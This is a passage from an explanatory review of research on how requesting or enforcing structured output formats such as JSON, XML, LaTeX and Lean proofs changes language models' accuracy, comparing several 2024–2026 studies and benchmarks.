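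Later results with a newer model showed much smaller effects than either side's headline results. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with strictly enforced schemas, and its score fell three points on GSM8K and rose three on last letters. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, by a programmer who had read both sides, reports that GPT-4o-mini did worse on some tasks with structured output and that the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were less clear.

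### Ten models, four formats

Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the performance lost by asking for a format from the performance lost by enforcing it. They compared free answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, the markup that scientists use for typesetting. Six of their ten models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and had 3 to 32 billion parameters. The other four were small commercial models.

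Three of the tasks had known answers: 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each (GPQA) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The fourth was 500 open-ended writing assignments. The prompts showed the grammar, worked examples or both, and each prompt ran with and without constrained decoding. The formats for the mathematics problems put a reasoning field before the answer, so the model could always write out its reasoning first.

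The open-weight results cover 144 comparisons: six models, three tasks and four formats, each with and without enforcement. Of these, 76 showed a statistically significant difference, with 72 losses and four gains. If the format made no difference, about seven comparisons would come out significant by chance, split roughly evenly between gains and losses, so chance could explain the four gains but not the 72 losses. Averaged over tasks and formats, the models lost between 1 and 7 points when the prompt only requested the format, and between 2 and 9 when the decoder enforced it.

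Mathematics accounted for 40 of the significant losses, puzzles for 26 and science questions for 6. The science test has fewer than half as many questions, which makes the same loss harder to detect, so the low count does not show that science questions are safe. Qwen3-32B, for example, lost about 7 points on both science and mathematics when asked for JSON.

Far more answers changed than these net losses suggest. Under a format request, 24% of the answers that had been right in free form became wrong. Since free-form accuracy averaged 61.5% and the net loss was about 4 points, roughly 15 questions in every 100 went from right to wrong and 11 went from wrong to right. The models sampled each answer only once, at the usual full randomness setting, so two free-form runs would also have disagreed on many questions. Answers flipped most often where the format made them much shorter or much longer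 than in free form. This fits the idea that the format cuts short or diverts the visible reasoning, though harder questions might also cause both the changes in length and the flips.

Writing scores also fell when five models had to write in LaTeX. A judge model, GPT-5.2, rated their work 5 to 16 points lower out of 100. To test whether the judge was penalizing the markup, Lee and colleagues removed it and had the judge score the bare prose. The scores were still 4 to 16 points lower, so the judge rated the prose itself as worse. No human readers graded it, and removing markup cannot correct for other biases, such as a preference for longer texts.

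To find out where the loss arises, the team held the prompt fixed and switched enforcement on and off. Requesting the format without enforcing it lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcement lowered them by a further 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed some significant effect. The effect appeared with the request alone in 36 of these, and only under enforcement in the other 3. Adding examples or a description of the schema to the prompt did not remove most of the loss.

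Enforcement is still worth the 1.6-point drop for a program that rejects broken records, because these scores include right answers in broken records. Only 56% of the outputs were valid without enforcement, compared with 92% with it. If validity and correctness were unrelated, such a program would receive a usable right answer about 32% of the time without enforcement and 51% with it.

### Recovering the loss

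Decoupling, in which the model answers freely and a second call reformats the answer, significantly improved scores in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered them in only 2. The average gain across all 72 was 6.8 points. Sometimes the result beat the free-form score (by 7 points for Qwen3-8B on science questions), which suggests that the second call also completed or corrected some answers. Decoupling roughly doubles the number of tokens.

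The team also tried extended thinking, in which the model writes a hidden scratchpad before its visible answer. The average gain was larger, at 9.2 points, but results were significantly worse in 11 of the 72 comparisons. The models wrote scratchpads of about the same length with or without a format request and hardly mentioned the format in them, so they seem to have reasoned much as they would have anyway.

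Some of that recovery may reflect a lower baseline. With thinking switched on, Olmo3-7B's free-form score fell from 43% to 32% on science questions and from 69% to 52% on puzzles, probably because its thinking often used up the 8,192 tokens allowed for each answer. A lower free-form score makes the format tax look smaller. The Qwen models are better evidence because thinking raised their free-form scores on mathematics and puzzles by 8 to 12 points, and their average tax with thinking on still stayed within about two points of zero on all three tasks.

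Thinking did not help with writing, where the loss from LaTeX was sometimes larger than before. A model can work out a number in a hidden scratchpad, but it still has to follow the format when writing the prose that readers judge. A second pass recovered most of the loss for some models and about half for others.

### Newer commercial models

Three newer commercial models behaved differently from the open-weight ones. When the prompt only requested a format, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average, and GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2.

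The average gains come largely from the logic puzzles, where a template seems to have made GPT-5.4-nano and Grok work through the clues more carefully. On mathematics and science alone, GPT-5.4-nano lost about 1.4 points, much less than most of the open-weight models. This shows that a format request need not seriously damage reasoning. Lee and colleagues cannot say whether the smaller loss is due to training on structured output, other training or model size, because the companies do not publish those details.

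Enforcement could still cause large losses. On mathematics, GPT-5.4-nano scored slightly higher than in free form when the decoder enforced JSON, but 59 points lower with enforced XML and 29 points lower with enforced LaTeX. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. With the same XML prompt and grammar, GPT-5.4-nano scored 30% and its predecessor, GPT-5-nano, scored 87%, probably because OpenAI had trained the newer model on enforced JSON and few other enforced formats. The other two newer models allowed enforcement only for JSON, and it caused no problems.

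### The request or the enforcement?

Verma (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about what lowers accuracy in "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*. The chapter compares three open-weight models on GSM8K, with five runs each and thinking switched off. The effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisier figure) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

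The table compares those results with the closest match in the other study, JSON output on mathematics problems with the grammar and examples in the prompt.

| Study and model | Task | Free form | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Verma, gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Verma, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |
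| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 84.0% | 72.5% | 67.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 84.4% | 79.1% | 74.6% |

The two studies disagree less than the chapter title suggests. Two of Verma's three models still scored higher with enforced JSON than with free-form answers, so their total tax was negative. The evidence that the decoder causes the loss comes mostly from Llama-3.1-8B. In the other study, enforcement also lowered both Qwen models' scores by about 5 points on these problems.

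Asking Qwen3-8B for JSON lowered its score by 11.5 points in one study and raised it by 4.2 in the other. Both studies used the same model, so a difference between models cannot explain the opposite results, but the difference in tasks could. GSM8K problems need a few steps of arithmetic, while competition problems need longer solutions full of symbols, which are more awkward to write inside a JSON field.

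Scoring could also account for several points. A program can easily find a JSON answer in its labelled field, but a free-form answer may be anywhere in the text. In another chapter, Verma scored the same free-form GSM8K answers from Qwen3-8B with three extraction rules and got accuracies from 55% to 90%. If the rule in the JSON experiment missed even a few correct free-form answers, asking for JSON would appear to help.

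Lee and colleagues found the reverse bias in their own data. Their first scoring program missed correct answers more often in the structured formats, especially Markdown, and measured an average loss of 10.1 points on mathematics. When a judge model compared the answers with the key, the measured loss fell to 6.6 points. Scoring errors can therefore inflate the tax or hide it. They are less likely on the puzzles and science questions, because those answers are single letters.

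Length limits can do the same. Verma's first run gave Qwen3-8B a free-form score of 27%, about a third of its usual score, because thinking was on by accident and the token limit cut off the answers. The mistake was easy to spot only because the score was so low.

The grammar matters too. On MATH-500, Lee and colleagues enforced an XML grammar that banned the signs < and > from the reasoning text, because XML uses them to mark tags. This meant that solutions to inequalities could not use the usual notation. Five of the six open-weight models scored 4 to 8 points lower when this grammar was enforced than when XML was only requested. With LaTeX, whose grammar did not ban those signs, the change for the same five models ranged from a 1-point gain to a 4.5-point loss. The ban may well explain part of the difference, though nobody has tested it separately.

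Something similar could explain Llama's 25-point loss, but Verma's chapter does not include the schema. Llama's results on GSM8K are hard to reconcile with any general rule about requesting versus enforcing a schema. Llama-3-8B lost 26 points in 2024 when Tam and colleagues only requested a schema. Kurt enforced one on the same model and got 78%, against 77% without it. Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later version, lost 25 points when Verma enforced one. Details of the prompt and schema probably matter more here than whether the schema is requested or enforced.

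*Constrained Decoding* (2026) supports this reading. It argues that if the prompt asks for exactly the format that the grammar accepts, enforcement removes only invalid outputs and so should do no harm. In its experiments with matched prompts and formats, constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained decoding, although reasoning inside JSON could still do worse than reasoning freely. The argument is a little too strong, because masking can cause distortion. But the distortion should be small when the prompt matches the format well, because the model would seldom leave the format anyway.

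"Enforcement" also covers several quite different mechanisms. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), a light JSON mode lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 9 points, a drop too small to be significant in that test. Forcing the model to answer through a function call reduced its accuracy to 10%, because it stopped writing out its reasoning.

On balance, asking open-weight models for structured output lowers their scores on hard problems more consistently than enforcing the format does. Enforcement usually takes off a few more points at most, but the loss can be ruinous for a particular model and grammar. Averages don't reveal these cases, so developers can only find them by testing the intended model with the intended schema.

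Verma found that enforcement also slowed generation, by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. Enforcement guarantees the form of the output but very little else. In a test of function calls, models had to name the right function and supply the right arguments. Enforcement raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls that parsed from 84.5% to 100%, but the share that were correct rose only from 52% to 57.5%. Calls from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B always parsed even without enforcement, and adding it did not change their accuracy of about 55%.

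### GPT-4o and the 43 scenarios

The best-known evidence against a capability tax comes from American Express. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* reported no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The method sorts each case into one of five causal diagrams, according to whether the format, the wording of the instruction, both or neither affects the answers. Since the experimenters set the format, an ordinary paired comparison would also support a causal conclusion. More usefully, they rewrote the system prompt in several ways and pooled the results, so a finding does not depend on one wording. They mostly requested the format in the prompt without enforcing it.

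The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of task and format, each counted at two significance levels. At the 5% level, format had a significant effect in 2 of the 24 pairs. JSON lowered GPT-4o's score on shuffled objects from 99% to 97%, and YAML raised it on last letters from 94% to 98%. At the 10% level, there was also a significant loss of 4 points with YAML on a coding task. Chance alone would produce about one significant result at the 5% level and two or three at the 10% level, so these data show little sign that format affects GPT-4o.

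But the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect. GPT-4o scored around 95% or higher in plain text on three of the eight tasks, which leaves little room for a format to matter. On a set of questions about running computer systems, JSON raised the score from 25% to 33%, but the change was not statistically significant. Many of the losses in the open-weight study were smaller than those 8 points. The finding is good evidence against large losses for GPT-4o on questions like these, but weak evidence about losses of two or three points.

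Yuan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was not sensitive to format on any task, making it more resilient than GPT-4o. This agrees with the effect of extended thinking on the Qwen models. Small open-weight models were more sensitive. Format affected them in 7 of 24 scenarios, and on some tasks they produced the requested format less than half the time. The main concern in *The Constraint Tax* (2026) is that the smallest models may fill in a valid schema with a wrong answer.

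### When the answer is itself a record

Most of these experiments used a two-field record ending in a number, a letter or a short string. Lee and colleagues expect the capability loss to be larger in real systems, which have ambiguous specifications and faulty examples. They think it may be smaller for simple extraction, where the model mainly has to find things in a text.

Extraction tasks need a different comparison because the answer is a record whatever the format. For example, a booking system that receives "a table for two in Lyon on Friday" must extract the number of people, the place and the day. Free prose isn't a natural baseline for this task, so researchers compare one structured format with another. Such studies measure how much the choice of format matters, but they cannot measure the tax as this reference defines it.

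*Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on filling in details of this kind or picking out names of people, places and other entities, using JSON, XML or simple labels written into the text. Across seven benchmarks, the choice of format changed the results by 2 to 46 points of F1, a score out of 100 that falls both when a model misses items and when it reports false ones. All three formats can carry the same information, so the differences must have other causes. A model may be more used to one format than another, or may break one more often, and a parser that discards a broken record loses every item in it.

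No format is best for every model and dataset, so Lepagnol and colleagues recommend testing the candidates on a small sample in each case and keeping the best. For small models that extract medical terms, however, *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found several formats consistently associated with better results, while training a model on many different formats brought no improvement. A team that measures a large loss with JSON may therefore be able to recover much of it by switching to another format that is just as easy to check.

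## Controlled experiments: how the schema cost varies with difficulty and model strength

Results so far conflict partly because studies tested different models on different questions. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Hengxin Fan proposes a rule that would explain much of the conflict. Under this rule, formatting reduces accuracy only when a model is near its capacity limit, because formatting then competes with reasoning. If so, the tax on a given task should shrink as models improve, but reappear on harder tasks.

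### Easy and hard mathematics

Fan tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The easy test used 100 math word problems from GSM8K, and the hard test used 100 competition problems from the top difficulty level of MATH, the collection MATH-500 is drawn from. Three more benchmarks covered logical deduction, tracking shuffled objects, and exam questions in law, physics and philosophy.

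The free-form prompt had 82 characters and the JSON prompt 1,774. The JSON prompt required the model to restate and classify the problem, list the known and unknown quantities, describe a strategy and its pitfalls, fill in seven fields for every step, and check the result before giving the final answer. Because instructions that long might do harm in any format, Fan added a control, a 1,280-character prose prompt that required the same analysis under plain headings.

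On GSM8K, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points. On the hard problems the models diverged:

| Model | Free form | Detailed prose | JSON | Change with JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | −0.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | −36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | – | 44.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | −28.0 |

The detailed prose prompt lowered Haiku's score by 8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 9, so the length of the instructions explains only part of the loss. An equivalent XML prompt lowered scores about as much as JSON did, so JSON's punctuation is unlikely to be the cause.

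On the three other benchmarks, which Fan ran only once, GPT-4o-mini lost between 8 and 24 points and Sonnet lost nothing. Haiku gained an average of 2 points on the exam questions, but it gained 15 points in law and lost 13 in physics. The template made the model consider each option in turn, which may suit law questions better than physics derivations.

### Running out of tokens

Most of Haiku's loss came from responses being cut off at the 2,048-token limit. Haiku reached that limit on 49 of its 100 JSON responses, and 45 of those were wrong. The schema put the final answer last, so a response that was cut off did not contain one.

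When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, Haiku's JSON score rose to 84.0%, which left a loss of 4.7 points. This score is higher than the 80.7% Haiku got with the detailed prose prompt in the main experiment. The 28-point gap between detailed prose and JSON, which the paper attributes to the format itself, therefore came mostly from the lower token limit.

The limit does not explain GPT-4o-mini's result, because the model never reached it, and quadrupling it raised the score only from 34% to 36%. Fan hypothesizes that the model does the mathematics worse because it has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks, field names and types at the same time. This is plausible, but outside researchers cannot inspect these closed models to check.

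### Longer schemas and forced tool calls

If formatting competes with reasoning, a more demanding schema should do more harm. Fan tested four of them on the hard problems:

| Model | Free form | Answer only | Reasoning, answer | Approach, steps, answer | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
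| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

A record with one field for reasoning and one for the answer caused essentially no drop in scores, even on hard problems. As the schema grew further, every model's scores fell except Sonnet's. The full schema is ten times as long as the next largest and also has more fields and deeper nesting, so the test can't separate the effects of length, field count and nesting.

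GPT-4o's 17% score with the answer-only schema reflects a separate effect. That schema gave it no room to write out its working. Haiku scored 90% with the same schema, presumably because it wrote out its working despite the instruction to return only the record.

Sonnet's result is less reliable than it looks. When Fan later repeated the full-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change on Anthropic's servers. But if that change lowered scores only with the full schema, the longest one, the drop would still be a large loss in performance from using that schema.

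The forced function calls that cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 10% had a median length of 328 tokens, compared with 752 for free-form answers. When the model could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. Given the same choice, GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before calling the function on 70 of 100 problems and also scored 57%, about the same as in free form. So the loss of accuracy came from the missing reasoning, not from the function call itself.

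Fan also tried a form of decoupling within a single response by prompting the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then put the solution into JSON. Haiku's score rose from 54% to 82%, recovering 80% of its loss, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37% to 57%, recovering 87%. GPT-4o reached 58%, slightly above its free-form score of 53%.

However, the delayed record was also much simpler than the full schema. It had about as many fields as the "approach, steps, answer" schema, and Haiku had scored 86% with that schema without any delay. Haiku's recovery may therefore come more from the shorter record than from the delay. GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for the delay, because the model scored 57% with delayed formatting and only 47% when it used the comparable schema from the start. This comparison is rough, since the two experiments ran at different times.

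### Does "spare capacity" explain anything?

Sonnet and Haiku had almost the same free-form score on the hard problems, yet the full schema lowered one model's score by 36 points and didn't lower the other's. Accuracy on a task therefore doesn't measure how much spare capacity a model has. If the only evidence of spare capacity is that a schema does no harm, then using spare capacity to explain the lack of harm is circular.

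Fan offers two measures that avoid this circularity. One is a model's average free-form score on the other hard benchmarks. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, models with lower averages tended to lose more (a rank correlation of 0.50, or 0.67 with most of Haiku's truncation removed). But the 16 combinations come from only four models, and GPT-4o-mini accounts for many of the large losses.

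The other measure is how many tokens a model needs for problems it can solve. On 77 hard problems that both models solved in free form, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. This does explain why Haiku ran out of room and Sonnet mostly did not. It explains less about GPT-4o-mini, which lost 28 points despite having room to spare.

Difficulty clearly matters, but a model's free-form score is a poor predictor of how much it will lose with structured output. GPT-4o-mini lost 24 points on shuffled objects, where it scored 90% in free form, but only 8 on logical deduction, where it scored 79%. Fan advises that structured output is safe where a model scores above 90% in free form, and the shuffled objects score is right at that threshold.

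### Why Haiku lost nothing elsewhere

The same Haiku 4.5 gained about a point on competition mathematics when Lee and colleagues asked it for JSON. The two studies differed in their problems, their schemas and their token limits, and Fan's follow-up tests make it possible to compare these:

| Study | Problems | Schema | Token limit | Free form | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | All levels | Reasoning, answer | 8,192 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
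| Fan | Hardest level | Reasoning, answer | 2,048 | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Fan | Hardest level | Full | 8,192 | 88.7% | 84.0% |
| Fan | Hardest level | Full | 2,048 | 88.7% | 52.5% |

Harder problems alone did not cause a loss, since Haiku did well on the hardest level with a two-field record. The large loss appeared only when a long schema was combined with a tight token limit. The studies are therefore compatible, and the claim that Haiku 4.5 has no format tax holds for short schemas. Many real schemas are closer to Fan's full one, though few require a commentary on every step.

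### The smallest models

Very small models, the kind that run on a phone or laptop, should have the least spare capacity. In *The Constraint Tax*, Jaideep Ray tested three such models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic, logic and text puzzles. Ray compared asking for JSON with enforcing an answer-only schema, so the results measure only the part of the tax that comes from enforcement.

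Enforcement raised the share of valid records from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. A program that discards invalid records would have received nearly as many correct answers with enforcement (11% of all outputs) as without it (12%). But valid records with wrong answers rose from 49.5% of all outputs to 88.9%, because enforcement turned failures that a parser would have caught into wrong answers that it could not detect.

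Ray also gave one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 200 requests to put a meeting in a calendar. Every record was valid with or without enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, only the duration was wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced a 180-minute one. The request stated the duration, so the format had no long reasoning to crowd out. Such a narrow error looks more like a bad interaction between one model and one grammar than a general shortage of capacity.

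The losses did not follow model size either. Enforcement lowered the Qwen2.5 models' scores by 12 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 20 at 1.5 billion and 15 at 3 billion. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved because it had been bad at producing JSON without enforcement. Ray says the study doesn't establish a scaling law. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), which covers five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, also distinguishes malformed records, which enforcement removes, from content errors, which vary with model size.

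### One task at two levels of difficulty

A cleaner way to test the effect of difficulty is to make the same task longer. *Constrained Decoding* does this with the last-letter task, using four names in the original version and eight in a harder one. The final answer must always be valid JSON. In one condition the model reasons inside the JSON, and in the other it reasons freely before writing it.

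Reasoning inside the record lowered Qwen3.5-2B's score by 6 points with four names and by 18 with eight. Qwen3.5-9B lost 4 points with four names and 8 with eight. Qwen3.5-27B lost between 2 and 3 points on both versions, although its score with free reasoning fell from 96% with four names to 84% with eight. Scores varied by several points from one prompt to another, so only the larger changes mean much.

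The accuracy lost to the schema can also shrink when a task gets harder. Llama-3-8B scored about 2% inside the record on both versions, while its score with free reasoning fell from 71% to 29%, so the loss shrank from about 69 percentage points to about 27. The loss in points should therefore be largest on tasks that a model can do with some difficulty.

### Frontier models

To test whether stronger models also lose accuracy when they answer in JSON, Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition. It solved 128 (96.2%) in free form and 121 (91.0%) in JSON. Ten problems were solved only in free form and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

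On graduate-level science questions, Opus lost 4 points, which could also be due to chance. Pooling the two tests gives a statistically significant result (*p* = 0.024), but Fan ran the pooled analysis after the fact and labels it exploratory. With extended thinking, the loss on AIME narrowed to 2.3 points, or about three problems. That fits with how well OpenAI's o3, which also reasons before it answers, held up.

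The Opus results are consistent with a small tax or none, and they don't show that the tax grows with difficulty. Fan takes the AIME result as evidence that even frontier models incur the tax near their limits, but a score of 96% is not near a limit, and by Fan's own rule JSON should have been safe there. On 500 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Opus scored only 28.8% in free form. Switching to JSON turned 41 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, a net loss of one question. Fan argues that these questions are too hard for format effects to be distinguishable from noise, but Opus had answered 144 of them correctly in free form, so its score had plenty of room to fall.

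Other recent tests also found little or no loss. *Prove What You Can* (2026) used an elaborate schema for logical proofs, in which each goal, step and verdict began with a free-text field for reasoning. Accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step answers on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. Laying out a derivation may help with logic problems, which could hide a small loss from the format, but the results show that a complicated schema need not reduce accuracy overall.

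*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a much bigger gain for o3-mini, from 59.8% with no format specified to about 88% when the prompt asked for JSON or XML. The paper attributes the gain to the model's hidden reasoning, but 59.8% is abnormally low for o3-mini, so the gain probably reflects a faulty baseline more than any benefit of the formats.

### A tax that may move to harder tasks

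Suppose a schema makes a model fail a third of the questions it can only just solve. If a 100-question test has 15 such questions, the tax is 5 points. A stronger model may find only 3 of those 100 questions that hard, which would reduce the tax to 1 point. But on a new test with 30 questions that it can only just solve, the stronger model would lose 10 points. The tax would therefore have grown on the hardest current work even though it had nearly disappeared on the old test.

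The first half of this prediction has good support. In 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points on GSM8K when Tam and colleagues asked for answers in a JSON schema. None of the four models Fan tested lost more than 4 points on the same benchmark, despite a far longer schema. The evidence for the second half comes mostly from small or older models, and Opus 4.7's results on Humanity's Last Exam count against it. The second half may also fail if models routinely reason before they fill in a record, because the format then need not reduce accuracy on hard questions. Developers can get models to do this through the design of the schema and the token limit, without waiting for a stronger model.

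Requiring structured output can also make answers less varied, which accuracy tests can miss. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave 44 models prompts with many equally good answers, such as "Pick a word." Asking for the answer in JSON raised the share of the most popular word, "serendipity", from 41% to 64%, and cut the number of different words from 52 to 36.

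The models included some of the strongest of 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers became markedly more conventional when it was asked for JSON, while those of Claude Opus 4.8, already conventional, barely changed. Claude Fable 5, asked to name a colour, never answered "cerulean" in ordinary chat and always did in JSON. None of these answers is wrong, so accuracy did not fall, but someone using a model to suggest names or research ideas through a JSON interface would get a narrower range of suggestions. Enforcing the schema made almost no further difference, so the narrowing came from the request for JSON.

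## Paired benchmarks: the same mathematics in prose and in Lean

In many of the schema experiments, a model could still reason freely inside a text field. Lean doesn't allow this in a proof, because its kernel checks every step. Several benchmarks now pose the same mathematical problems in prose and in Lean, so researchers can estimate how much worse a model performs when its proofs must be machine-checkable.

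### What a prose proof leaves out

Consider the claim that 1/log(*x* + 2) ≤ 1/log 2 for every *x* > 0. A prose proof takes one sentence: log(*x* + 2) is larger than log 2, so its reciprocal is smaller. In Lean, the proof looks like this:

```lean
theorem recip_log_le (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) :
    1 / Real.log (x + 2) ≤ 1 / Real.log 2 := by
  have h2 : 0 < Real.log 2 := Real.log_pos (by norm_num)
  have h : Real.log 2 ≤ Real.log (x + 2) := by
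    apply Real.log_le_log
    · norm_num
    · linarith
  exact one_div_le_one_div_of_le h2 h
```

The first `have` proves that log 2 is positive. The prose proof omits this step, but it is needed because taking reciprocals reverses an inequality only when both numbers have the same sign. The second `have` compares the two logarithms, which requires proofs that 2 is positive and that 2 is at most *x* + 2. Lean's automatic procedures `norm_num` and `linarith` supply them. The last line cites a theorem by its exact name in Mathlib, Lean's main library. If a model gets the name wrong or gives the hypotheses in the wrong order, Lean rejects the proof.

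One problem in Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics, asks for a bounded continuous function *f* on the positive numbers that tends to zero, but for which the integral of |*f*|ᵖ is infinite for every *p* > 0. In prose, it is enough to choose *f*(*x*) = 1/log(*x* + 2) and observe that the logarithm grows more slowly than any power of *x*, so *f*ᵖ eventually exceeds a multiple of 1/*x*, whose integral is infinite. A model's accepted Lean proof takes 66 lines. It derives an explicit bound for the logarithm's growth, (log(*x* + 2))ᵖ ≤ (2*p*)ᵖ*x* for *x* > 2.

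*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured this expansion on textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis. It split each solution into the separate claims that a formal proof would have to establish, and found an average of 8.66. Textbook authors often don't state that a quantity is nonzero, that a series converges or that a function is defined at a point, but a formal proof has to include these facts.

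### Scores on the same problems

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) has 200 algebra problems, half at graduate level (FATE-H) and half at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond (FATE-X). *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 undergraduate exercises and 100 doctoral exam questions in analysis. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers optimization and numerical methods. *QuantumLean-Bench* has 932 problems from quantum physics, computing, cryptography and related fields. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced Lean-IMO-Bench, which has 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows how often models succeeded in prose and in Lean without an agent.

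| Benchmark | Model | Prose | Prose attempts, grader | Lean | Lean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-H | DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 1, mathematicians | 0% | 64 |
| FATE-X | DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 1, mathematicians | 0% | 64 |
| MA-ProofBench, undergraduate | GLM-5.1 | 90% | 1, GPT-5.5 | 1% | 32 |
| MA-ProofBench, doctoral | GLM-5.1 | 75% | 1, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 32 |
| CAM-Bench | Five models | 70–84% | 1, – | 2–20% | 32 |
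| QuantumLean-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 96% | –, rubric of 0 to 2 | 36% | – |
| Lean-IMO-Bench, Basic | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prose), 3.1 Pro (Lean) | 55% | 1, human experts | 20% | 128 |
| Lean-IMO-Bench, Advanced | Gemini 2.5 Pro (prose), 3.1 Pro (Lean) | 18% | 1, human experts | 3% | 128 |

The comparison favours Lean because a problem usually counted as solved in Lean if any of 32 to 128 attempts passed, while the prose scores mostly come from a single attempt. The gaps would be wider if both had the same number of attempts.

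Lenient grading works in the other direction, since a human or model grader may miss an error that the kernel would catch, but it is unlikely to explain gaps this large. To account for the whole gap on FATE-H, the mathematicians would have had to pass 71 faulty proofs out of 100. Jiang and colleagues also gave FATE problems to doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra, who solved 73% of the FATE-H problems they received and 21% of the FATE-X ones in prose. DeepSeek-R1 therefore did about as well in prose as specialists working under time pressure, but solved none of the problems in Lean.

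Because the Lean-IMO-Bench rows compare an older model's prose with a newer model's Lean, they don't measure a capability tax. Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably have scored higher in prose than its predecessor, so the true gap is likely larger than the gap in the table.

The GPT-5.4 result on *QuantumLean-Bench* also needs care because its two Lean scores are far apart. Strict accuracy was 36.1%, but the average mark was 62.1% of the maximum. If strict accuracy means full marks, about half of the Lean answers earned one point out of two. Lean's kernel either accepts a proof or rejects it, so the rubric must have included credit for more than accepted proofs.

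### Reasoning or translation?

DeepSeek-R1 wrote a full prose proof before writing any Lean, without being asked, so Jiang and colleagues could examine cases where the mathematics was right and the Lean was wrong. Of 71 such responses on FATE-H, 70 cited Mathlib theorems that do not exist or used real ones incorrectly, and 70 broke Lean's rules on syntax, types or proof structure. None of the Lean proofs followed a different argument from the prose.

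Kung and colleagues tested this more directly by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct prose proof of each Olympiad problem and asking it to write the proof in Lean. The proofs hardly helped. The share of problems solved within 128 attempts stayed at 20.0% on the Basic set and 3.3% on the Advanced set, and the average single-attempt success rate on the Advanced set rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. If the model had mainly lacked the mathematical idea, a correct proof should have helped much more.

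Skill in Lean also varies separately from skill in mathematics. On the undergraduate half of MA-ProofBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 85 correct prose proofs to GLM-5.1's 90, but proved seven theorems in Lean to GLM-5.1's one.

Some of the loss does come from worse reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was better at the mathematics itself when the prompt asked only for a prose proof, much as the models in *The Format Tax* did better when they weren't asked for JSON. Lean also requires planning that prose does not, because the model has to break its argument into lemmas small enough to prove and general enough to use. Long and colleagues examined the problems that two specialized proving agents had failed to solve. The most common difficulty, present in more than two thirds of the failures, was dividing up the proof or managing a long one.

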